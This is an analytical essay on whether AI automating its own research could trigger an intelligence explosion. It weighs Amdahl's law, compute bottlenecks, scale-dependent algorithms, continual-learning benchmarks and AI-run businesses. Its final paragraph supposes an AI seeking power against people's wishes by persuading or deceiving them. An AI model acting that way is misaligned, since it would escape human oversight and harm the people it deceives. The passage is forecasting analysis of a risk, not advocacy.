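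Mathematics gives their description some support because it allows a comparison within one subject. Tao divides solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting the community to accept it and giving it a permanent place in the theory. AI has become extremely good at the first two, but its explanations are much less impressive. According to Tao, they often dwell on trivial steps, hurry past the most original part and fail to relate the result to earlier work. The models have the same mathematical knowledge in both cases, so a lack of it can't account for the difference.

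It is harder to show that the chasm between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing. Progress on verifiable tasks was clearly fast, since AI went from disproving Erdős's conjecture to proving the Riemann hypothesis in exactly six months, but we have no comparable measure for open-ended tasks. AI's explanations may have improved a great deal without yet being good, just as attempts to reproduce the 2018 debate experiment improved for years before one fully worked. Tao himself expects AI to become considerably better at explaining proofs too if it continues to advance in mathematics. Kapoor is also not an independent source on this question, having worked on the NeurIPS trial, which provides some of the best evidence that AI is weak on open-ended tasks.

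Dividing tasks into verifiable and unverifiable also leaves out some important differences. AI does very well at persuasion, which has no correct answer, while the success of a large training run can be verified, but only at great expense. Wherever the line is drawn, AI research includes tasks on both sides, and a company can move some of them across by finding a cheaper test. Scaling laws provided such a test for part of the decision about large runs. Discovering the next one would be open-ended work, and there is least evidence about whether AI can do work of that kind by itself.

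## What follows if messy tasks and large experiments stay slow

If AI makes 80% of research work instant and leaves the other 20% as slow as before, research runs at most five times faster. Computer engineers call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 80%, a tenfold gain on the automated work makes the project 3.6 times faster, and a hundredfold gain makes it 4.8 times faster. Extending AI to the rest of the work helps more than further speeding up the part it already does. AI that did 95% of the work only ten times as fast would make the project 6.9 times faster, more than any speedup of the first 80% alone could achieve.

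Newman's *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used this arithmetic against the AI 2027 scenario's forecast of ever larger speed-ups. A follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, partly withdraws the criticism. Newman had assumed that the scenario's "superhuman AI researcher" would be superhuman only at what people with that job title do. The term seems instead to mean AI that can do every activity involved in making better models. On that definition, Amdahl's law would no longer limit progress once AI reached the milestone, but messy work might make reaching it take longer than Newman had thought.

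The limit of five also requires the last 20% to stay as slow as it is now. AI that was no better than people at this work but thought 30 times as fast would shorten it too. The limit holds only if AI is too poor at the work to help, or if something other than thinking time makes the work slow, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar arithmetic to the algorithms themselves. In their example, an AI system depends on two processes whose computing costs add up. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by:

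1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI can improve only the second process. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in running a finished model more efficiently, and least where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. In the table, both efficiencies start at 1 and only A2 improves.

| A2 | Overall efficiency A | Gain from the latest tenfold improvement | Effect on A of a further 1% gain in A2 |
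|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.50% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 82% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9% | 0.001% |

No improvement in A2 can lift A above 1, because the first process still costs as much as it did at the start.

The last column shows why this produces a temporary spurt. A better second process speeds up the next improvement only if it makes the whole system more efficient, and so makes AI more capable. At the start, half of each percentage gain in the second process carries over to the whole system, but after a tenfold improvement, less than a tenth does. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while, as it would at the start of a lasting explosion, and then stall.

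The example holds A1 fixed, but in practice people would keep working on it. If they improved it by 30% a year, overall efficiency would eventually grow at about that rate, however fast AI improved the rest. Progress would return to roughly the human pace, but efficiency would already be at a higher level.

A spurt can be large. In this example, the total gain is at most a factor of two because the two processes cost the same at the start. If the process that AI can improve accounted for 99% of the cost, the gain could reach a factor of 100. But some processes have little room for improvement. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, low-level code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

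They see signs of such limits in METR's NanoGPT trial. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, much sooner than people's did. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples. An agent can reach apples only up to a certain height, and adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help once those are gone. A more capable model can reach higher apples, so the plateau is weak evidence of how quickly the next model would get past it.

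### If the human share keeps shrinking

Both calculations assume that AI never learns to do the remaining work. Tadepalli drops this assumption. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share α of research tasks. Even if AI labour on those tasks is unlimited, the total amount of research can't exceed:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, and σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on some tasks makes up for a shortage on others. If σ is 0, the extra work doesn't help at all, and a human share of 20% gives the familiar limit of five times the original amount of research. With the same 20% share, the limit rises to 62 times at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, and to about 13,000 times at 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range. The limit therefore depends heavily on σ. The central value comes from Epoch AI's general model of AI automation, not from observations of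 AI research.

To estimate how fast the human share shrinks, Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a person and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. From the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes just under half of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would not grow in a software-only explosion.

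Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the ceiling about 3.45 times, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, but doubles the efficiency of the AI workers only about 1.07 times. These two figures are analogous to r, the return to software research. Like r, both have to exceed 1, because automating more tasks without making AI more efficient just spreads the same chips over more work.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. The only obstacle was slow growth in efficiency in 37%, and a human share that shrank too slowly in 7%. Both obstacles were present in the other 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

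These results suggest that messy tasks are rarely the decisive obstacle, but the model leaves out much of what makes them an obstacle. It ranks tasks only by length, and its trend comes from METR's fairly clean tasks.

We can use Tadepalli's figures to estimate how slowly the horizon on messy research would have to grow to prevent an explosion. The model uses a horizon that doubles every 131 days. With the other central estimates unchanged, the human share would shrink too slowly for an explosion if the doubling time were longer than about 15 months. The threshold is lower in the simulations, because their typical result is 2.01 instead of 3.45. With a doubling time of about nine months, the human share would shrink too slowly in half of them. Nobody has measured the doubling time for messy research, so it could be above or below either threshold.

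If AI never learned some of the tasks, the result would again be a spurt. But with σ at 0.61 and a permanent human share of 5%, the amount of research could grow about 2,000-fold before the spurt ended, so the difference between a spurt and an explosion might hardly matter.

### Whether plenty of clean work can replace judgement

The calculations so far also assume that research will need the same kinds of work as it does today. Greenblatt's thought experiment gives a reason to doubt this. It imagines AI that is a trillion times faster and cheaper at easily checked tasks, and a laboratory with such AI might rely on small experiments alone.

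His more realistic claim is that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would be enough for a large speed-up. He bases this on his view, given in his April post for Redwood Research, that a lot of current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. AI with somewhat better taste might resemble such engineers and do, without help, work that would take humans months.

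He sees the cost of checking as a big limit on this. If AI learned more than people do from each expensive experiment, he thinks the speed-up would be massive and might even amount to full automation. But AI would need taste at least as good as the top human experts', which he considered at least several years away at the current rate of progress.

AI reached this point much sooner on small experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test later in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less computing time than the best human expert. This is good evidence that better judgement can make up for a shortage of chips, at least when each experiment takes hours on one chip and produces a clear score.

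### Labour and computing power

Better AI supplies more and better research labour, but in a software-only explosion the computing power for experiments stays fixed. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, the same kind of number as Tadepalli's σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. For labour and computing power, it is the percentage by which a company increases its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power.

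If the elasticity is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of computing power. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the result. The table uses a standard formula that gives both inputs equal weight, and shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour increases and computing power doesn't.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
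|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

The difference is small when labour grows tenfold but very large when it grows a thousandfold. So even a noticeable speed-up in research from AI may not show whether a shortage of chips will later stop it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in computing power per employee with changes in wages and the cost of renting chips. They used two models, which gave opposite answers.

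The first model treats computing power itself as the input. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by buying far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so labour could readily replace computing power.

The second model's input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those AI models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that their researchers needed them. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

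Whether an explosion is plausible depends on which of these models is right. With an elasticity above 1, the usual condition on r applies. With an elasticity below 1, progress could keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because it would mean that even a fixed human workforce could set off an explosion.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. Using the wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, but then it could badly distort the second model, which in effect assumes that the number of large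 experiments never changed.

The first model has better data, but there are two reasons to doubt its result. If the model were correct, accounting for the size of the largest AI models should not have changed the estimate, but it lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. The first model's estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power another way.

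Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make an explosion much harder, because r multiplied by labour's share of the research budget would then have to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research is roughly the same, r would have to exceed 3. The estimate of 1.89 for language models, multiplied by a third, gives 0.63, so the loop would die out.

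AI companies could produce better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, or run a cheaper version of the experiment with AI agents as the labour. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Progress that depends on scale

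The largest experiments may be important for another reason. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions made language models more efficient to train. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of about 22,000. The researchers trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and measured how much computing power each invention saved.

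Most of the expected gain did not appear at small scale. All the inventions tested saved a factor of 7.9 together, and adding published estimates for other inventions brought the total to 76.

The gain from some inventions grew with the size of the training run. The most important was the Transformer, which replaced an older type of neural network called the LSTM and is now used in nearly all language models. As the researchers trained larger models, the Transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold. They then extended this trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the inventions at that size, including 352-fold from an early form of the Transformer and 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

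These two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. This challenges Greenblatt's view that much progress comes from uninteresting research, because one invention contributed more than all the small improvements combined. But the study didn't test improvements in data and left out everything after 2023, including the training of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most software progress might come from better data. Improving data takes much patient filtering and testing, which would suit fast engineers with moderate taste.

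The large totals are also extrapolated from experiments whose biggest model had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with size, so the direction of the finding is more certain than the exact numbers.

If the finding is right, some of what looks like steady software progress comes from companies buying more chips. An invention from 2017 grew more valuable because companies used it in ever larger training runs. That source of growth would disappear if the number of chips were fixed.

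Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect from an earlier version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every seven months if the growth in training runs is included. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations, which is tiny by today's standards, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months. Almost all of the progress at that fixed size came from the Transformer, so the pace would have been far slower without it.

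Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose an AI's capability is its training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, where A measures the quality of its algorithms. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 increases capability from 20 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. An automated laboratory might then discover excellent algorithms that it couldn't use until it had more chips.

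They also reply that companies may have invented algorithms suited to large training runs because the companies expected to keep buying chips. Companies had little reason to look for ways to get the most out of a fixed number of chips, although academic laboratories do some of this. An automated laboratory with no prospect of more chips would have a strong reason to look for such methods. We can't tell how many it would find from a period in which computing power grew rapidly.

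Forethought adds that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each new scale makes new algorithms useful, an explosion that began after years of further chip purchases might have far more algorithms left to discover than researchers have had so far. The finding is therefore a reason to expect slower progress if the past is a good guide, but it also gives a reason to doubt that the past is a good guide.

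Davidson and Houlden's forecast already includes part of this slowdown, because it allows for the loss of easy discoveries at new scales. Subtracting the whole effect again would count that part twice. But Gundlach and colleagues show that old discoveries would also stop growing in value.

### How large runs become messy

Deciding what goes into a very large training run is messy mainly because the run is expensive. With unlimited chips, a company could train one model with a proposed change and one without it, and keep the better one. The decision would be as easy to check as a change to a small program. A company that can afford only two or three such runs has to judge from incomplete evidence which changes to include.

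Scale dependence makes the judgement harder, because small experiments can mislead researchers about the changes that matter most. In 2020, for example, researchers at OpenAI published rules for balancing model size and training data that favoured model size too heavily. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models in their experiments. The rules worked about as well as the correct ones at the sizes they had tested, but became increasingly wasteful as training runs grew. A group at DeepMind published better rules in 2022.

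An automated laboratory that ran thousands of similar small experiments might have reached the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. More work on clean tasks would have helped only if someone had questioned whether the results would hold at larger sizes.

The Transformer is a more encouraging case. It was already several times more efficient than the LSTM in very small runs, so nobody needed a huge experiment to notice it. However, Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A laboratory that chose ideas by small experiments would discard these algorithms.

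More efficient software alone doesn't remove the limit on large experiments. If a new method halves the computing power needed for a given ability, a company can repeat its old experiments with half as much. But a test as large as the company's biggest training run still takes as many chips as before. Whitfill and Wu's second model therefore uses a count of large experiments that software progress doesn't change.

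### Ways round the shortage of large experiments

Careful AI engineers could waste fewer experiments by avoiding some of the bugs and badly chosen settings that researchers now make up for with extra computing power. But on the difficult research task Greenblatt gave an AI in early 2026, it spent most of its time making small adjustments and waiting for large numbers of runs. He thought better instructions could easily fix some of this.

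Choosing experiments better could produce a large gain but not a lasting acceleration. If researchers currently learn something from only one experiment in five, avoiding all the others would let them run five times as many useful experiments, but better choices could add nothing beyond that.

A company could also make its largest models smaller. If 9% of its ideas work and it has enough computing power for three full-sized runs, it has about a 25% chance of finding a good idea. If it trains models with a tenth of the computing power, it can do 30 runs, and the chance rises to 94%.

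Greenblatt thinks companies are already, to some extent, keeping models small enough to train new ones often. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested this is one reason the price of using the best models has risen only from about $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 to about $50 for Mythos, although companies now have far more computing power. But better chips and more efficient software also lower prices, so prices are weak evidence about model size.

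Smaller runs lose some of the benefit of inventions that work best at large scale. Switching to them also increases the number of attempts only once, unless the company keeps shrinking its models. It could do that only if software improved fast enough to make each smaller model better than the larger one before it.

Better prediction from small runs is more promising, because it could keep improving. If a company could learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it could do a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this advantage in their second model and show that if it is constant, however large, it doesn't change whether an explosion happens. To change that, AI would have to get steadily better at prediction, so that smaller and smaller runs were enough.

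OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4 show that this can work when researchers plan to use one known method at a larger size. Choosing between two methods is harder, because researchers have to know how the gap between them changes with size. They can measure this by testing both at several small sizes, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the Transformer and the LSTM. But small errors in the measured trend grow quickly when researchers extrapolate to much larger sizes. If the gap grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the predicted gap about fourfold when the final run uses a million times more compute than the tests.

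An automated laboratory could reduce such errors by running many more small tests and checking its predictions against medium-sized runs before starting a large one. That would turn part of the messy decision into a clean task. But these smaller runs would not reveal abilities that appear only in large models, or faults that arise only when thousands of chips work together.

Finally, the laboratory could look for methods that don't need very large runs. Greenblatt believes that a company could now train a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with the computing power used to train GPT-3. He estimates that Mythos used a little over a thousand times as much as GPT-3. If he is right, developers could reproduce a large part of the progress since GPT-3 without using more computing power. He estimates that achieving five years' worth of AI progress this way would take about eight years' worth of improvements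 in algorithms.

This is the best reason to think that a fixed stock of chips leaves plenty of room for improvement. It is weaker evidence that AI could find the improvements without more chips, because researchers developed today's methods while their computing power was growing several-fold each year. A more direct test would give AI researchers a fixed number of chips for a year and measure whether their progress on larger models sped up or slowed down.

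## Whether the loop would produce ability outside AI research

Suppose that neither messy research nor a shortage of chips stops the loop, and an automated laboratory keeps improving its own algorithms. Its models would be superb at AI research, but the loop could continue without them getting much better at other work, such as running a company, raising a chip factory's output or winning a negotiation.

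### Narrow and broad acceleration

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop runs on narrow capabilities alone. The growth of broad capabilities, those that matter to the rest of the economy, depends on how fast algorithms improve and on the pass-through, the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. If the pass-through is constant, broad capabilities accelerate together with the algorithms. They can still accelerate if it falls slowly. But if it falls sharply with each gain in algorithms, broad capabilities slow down even as research speeds up.

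In the notation of Jones's model, research accelerates if λ − β is above zero. The condition for broad capabilities to accelerate as well is:

λ − β + s > 0

Here s is the percentage change in the pass-through when efficiency rises by 1%, so it is negative if the pass-through weakens. Suppose λ − β is 0.2, which makes algorithmic progress about 15% faster with each doubling of efficiency. The table shows the speed of progress relative to its starting speed, for two rates at which the pass-through might weaken.

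| Doublings of efficiency | Algorithms | Broad capabilities, if the pass-through falls 10% per doubling | Broad capabilities, if it falls 20% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

In the last column, algorithms are improving four times as fast after ten doublings as at the start. Broad capabilities are still improving, but at less than half their original speed.

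Cunningham and colleagues suggest why the pass-through might weaken. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so AI may surpass people at improving algorithms while a lack of data holds it back in other practical fields. They also use an index of many benchmarks to estimate a term like s for AI capabilities in general, and find that the term is close to zero. This is mildly encouraging for broad capabilities, but benchmarks cover only work that can be scored, so the index could miss a weakening limited to work that is hard to score.

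They call the clean division between narrow and broad acceleration a strong simplification. The abilities that accelerate would probably include much of mathematics and programming, so the wider world would feel the effects unevenly. For example, computational chemistry might produce new materials while progress in messier fields stays slow. They consider this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

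A narrow acceleration could also become a broad one. Like Forethought, Cunningham and colleagues think an automated laboratory might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples. But agents that are good at finding small, measurable gains might never make such a breakthrough.

### Reed's argument

Reed gives a detailed argument that most outside skills would not keep up. It grants that AI will automate AI research and then proceeds in five steps:

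1. Most skills come only from practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have no data on which a model could practise.
3. Learning from fewer examples doesn't help, because for most work the relevant examples don't exist.
4. Simulations can't replace them, because the results of much work depend on what people want, and nobody knows that in advance.
5. A laboratory cut off from the economy would therefore improve only on its own tests.

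Reed takes AI's uneven abilities as evidence that it needs practice. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are not close to being able to practise law. He also cites an account by Mechanize, the company that builds practice tasks, in which an engineer spends a week correcting a single failure observed in a leading model. Reed thinks AI companies would not need such piecemeal work if skill spread easily from one task to another.

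Models train on a large part of everything people have written, but Reed argues that the data is still missing because most of this text describes work without recording the steps of doing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero, a chess program, on chess commentary instead of games. A program trained that way could learn to write like an expert and still choose bad moves. Programming is an exception because the code people post online is the work itself. There is no similar archive for raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group.

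AlphaZero didn't need records of human games. It could learn by playing against itself because the rules of chess are complete and settle the result of every game. Reed doubts that anyone could simulate a market this way. Customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so some of the data doesn't exist until someone offers them a product. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning.

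The last step explains the title of Reed's essay. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A laboratory could write a test of how well a model would run for president, train its models until they all passed, and still not know whether any of them would win votes.

Reed admits that parts of the argument are guesses, and the claim about simulation seems the weakest. A simulation can be useful practice without being exact, and companies often predict demand from past behaviour. AI is already more persuasive than professional canvassers, even though persuasion depends on strangers' preferences. Reed could reply that persuasion takes place in words, and that the internet contains many examples of people arguing.

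Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed share his doubts about simulation but are more hopeful about the remedy. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

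### Learning a job after arriving

Greenblatt defended a similar idea on the Dwarkesh Podcast, arguing that a model wouldn't have to know how to make chips before it arrived at TSMC. Developers could train it in a huge variety of environments where it has to work out what is going on, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources, and where a mistake can leave it much worse off. The model would get better at learning, and could then pick up process engineering at the factory.

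His example of how this already works is a model learning an unfamiliar code base, meaning all the code behind a large program. He estimates that in an hour, a model such as Mythos 5 can understand one about as well as a person does after a few weeks. Its understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the program for two years. Models from early 2025 reached perhaps the understanding a person gains in a day.

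These are impressions, not measurements, and models have had more practice in programming than in any other field. A code base also doesn't change while the model reads it, and the model can run the code to check its understanding. A model has fewer chances to check its understanding of a chip factory, and much of what the factory's engineers know may not be written down.

Patel doubted that general intelligence helps so much in unfamiliar fields. He said that the clever people he knows are not very effective in fields they don't understand, and that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that someone good at picking up new fields would do a pretty good job, given time to train, talk to people and practise. He considers most fields fairly shallow.

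The two examples differ mainly in preparation, so the disagreement is partly about how long preparation takes and whether AI can speed it up. Faster thinking shortens the time spent on study. A fast model could read every available account of past talks with Iran in an afternoon. But it would still have to wait to see how the other side reacted, and it would have few real negotiations to learn from.

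### How a laboratory would recognise a good learner

Reed anticipates the reply about learning on the job. He asks how researchers in an isolated data centre could tell which of two learning methods was better without real problems to test them on. He points out that human learning evolved through exposure to a great variety of real problems.

His experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, illustrates the concern. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is useless within five minutes of play. But the example shows the limits of planning in advance, and Greenblatt's claim is about a player who adapts during the game. A laboratory could test that ability with games its models had never seen.

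Patel raised the same difficulty. An automated laboratory would have to find out whether its next model could run a business or negotiate a trade deal, just as OpenAI had to try GPT-4.5 to learn how good it was, and no one can turn such long tasks into tests.

Greenblatt suggested keeping some kinds of environment out of training and using them only for testing. The laboratory could also give a model strange real-world tasks that last a few days. A model that did well on those would probably also do well on longer ones, though he added that the details would vary.

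This partly answers Reed's objection. A laboratory can compare two learning methods on a set of unfamiliar problems, as long as performance on that set predicts performance on other real problems. But nobody has shown that success in artificial environments, or over a few days, predicts success in a job that lasts for months, so that part of his objection remains.

### Learning unfamiliar games

One test from 2026 closely matches Greenblatt's proposal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When it launched, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that GPT-5.6 scored 8% in early July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% two weeks later, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. By mid-November, models from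 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it used about half as many. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs, regardless of how much computing goes into each move. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure.

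Much of the improvement came from better memory. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard test, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 98.6% at the same setting with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Poor memory therefore explains part of the apparent inability to learn, and engineers could fix it without retraining the model.

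These results weaken Reed's evidence from board games, which dates from May. Still, the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games once the benchmark was public. The scores show that AI can learn a small, closed world with little experience, but a successful employee has to do this in a much larger and less predictable one.

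### Learning at work

Tests that resemble jobs give less impressive results. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six kinds of task, each with a hidden pattern that a model can discover only by doing the work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

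Each system did the tasks twice, once with its experience from earlier tasks and once starting afresh on each task. The researchers divided the difference in scores by the most the system could have gained. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in view. None of the specialised memory systems gained as much. Agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. In a task comparing medical studies, no system found the hidden pattern, and spurious correlations seemed to mislead them all.

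In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), five agents worked through series of related machine learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. Agents that kept their files and history found good solutions sooner, but their final results were not reliably better. A quarter of the way through, they led fresh copies of themselves by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Half an hour may have been enough for the fresh copies to catch up, which would not be true of a job that takes months to learn.

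*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers the widest range of jobs, with 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five connected assignments, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an outdated processor core. The agent must review newer versions, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt a fix to the old design, obtain security approval and write a notice for customers.

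Claude Opus 5 did best. With one chance to revise each failed assignment, it passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks. Assignments it never reached count as failures, so these figures understate how well it did on the later ones. It passed 86% of the first assignments. At each later stage, it passed between 66% and 85% of the assignments it reached, with no steady decline, even though later assignments had more requirements. But the tasks in which it got that far were probably the easier ones. The test also didn't include agents whose memory was erased between tasks for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the tested agents learned from experience.

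None of these three studies included GPT-6 or any later model. Claude Opus 5, among the strongest models they tested, had scored only 30% on ARC-AGI-3. If the ability to learn new games carries over to jobs, newer models should do much better on the studies' tests. If they don't, that would support Reed's view that progress on artificial problems is weak evidence of progress on real ones.

AI agents can also share experience in a way that human employees cannot. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that experience stored by one agent was also useful to agents running on other models. An AI company might therefore need only a few copies of a model to learn a job, and every other copy could then use what they had learned. Reed may be right that real practice is necessary, but sharing experience would reduce the amount needed.

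### AI in charge of a business

A few companies have tested AI on real businesses. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the trial as close to success, with some curious failures. A later AI-run vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom did worse. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people quickly manipulated its agent.

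Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in both experiments, went from the vending machine to AI-run stores and cafés within about a year, according to Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that an agent called Mona analysed a café's lease, drew up a list of priorities and advertised jobs within days. Mona also negotiated with suppliers, hired staff and managed purchasing.

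These accounts come largely from Andon Labs itself, and a single café doesn't show whether an ordinary manager would have done better. Even so, Mona could do many parts of the job from the first day, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Reed's claim that AI needs records of a job to do it. Many people have written about running cafés, and that commentary seems to have been quite useful to Mona.

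The experiments also suggest how real practice and simulation can work together. Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that an agent has to keep profitable for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version draws on lessons from real deployments and adds difficulties such as dishonest or hostile suppliers. Reed is right that Andon Labs needed the real world to find out what its test was missing. But it needed only a few shops, not deployment throughout the economy, to improve a simulation that any number of models can use.

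### Which outside skills would matter

On the podcast, Greenblatt argued that AI could transform the world without having every human skill. It could do so if it were extremely good at designing chips and robots, building chip factories, organising production and developing AI for new fields. It could then greatly expand the supply of computing power and machines, even if it was poor at politics. Patel compared such an AI to a visitor arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns, who would hardly need to understand Parliament.

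The skills differ in how easily AI could practise them and in what they would make possible.

| Skill | How AI could practise | Main difficulty | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips | Simulation, then test chips | Manufacturing a test chip takes months | More computing power from each factory |
| Running a chip factory | Records and trials at a working factory | The chipmaker controls both | More chips |
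| Operating robots | Simulation and physical trials | Simulations leave out details | Physical work without people |
| Running a company | Simulated and real businesses | Results depend on customers and rivals | More income and influence |
| Political strategy | Mostly study and short conversations | Few attempts, and each can take years | Power over institutions |

Reed's argument applies differently to technical and social skills. The yield of a chip factory doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so the argument about unknown preferences has little force there. The argument about missing data still applies, because AI companies don't have the factory's records, but a contract with one chipmaker could solve that problem. Reed expects organisations with valuable data to have more bargaining power than they realise.

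Physical testing would still take time. Reed thinks current AI could help people design better drones faster, but doubts that even a much later model could design a better one on its own, without advice from soldiers or seeing its first prototypes fail. Better judgement could reduce the number of prototypes needed, but each would still need a test flight.

Patel's comparison with the eighteenth century also makes the task look too easy, because the visitor in it arrives with the ships already built. An AI company would first have to get land, permits, equipment and workers from people who might refuse or, as Greenblatt and Mallen pointed out, bargain.

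How much this matters depends on whether the AI is working for people or against them. A company or government could leave negotiations to its own staff and use AI for the engineering, so the AI's weak political skills would be only a small handicap. An AI trying to gain power against people's wishes would have no such staff, so it would have to persuade people, deceive them or manage without their help. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small lead in technical skill could grow into a large difference in power between companies or countries. That could happen even if AI had weak political skills.

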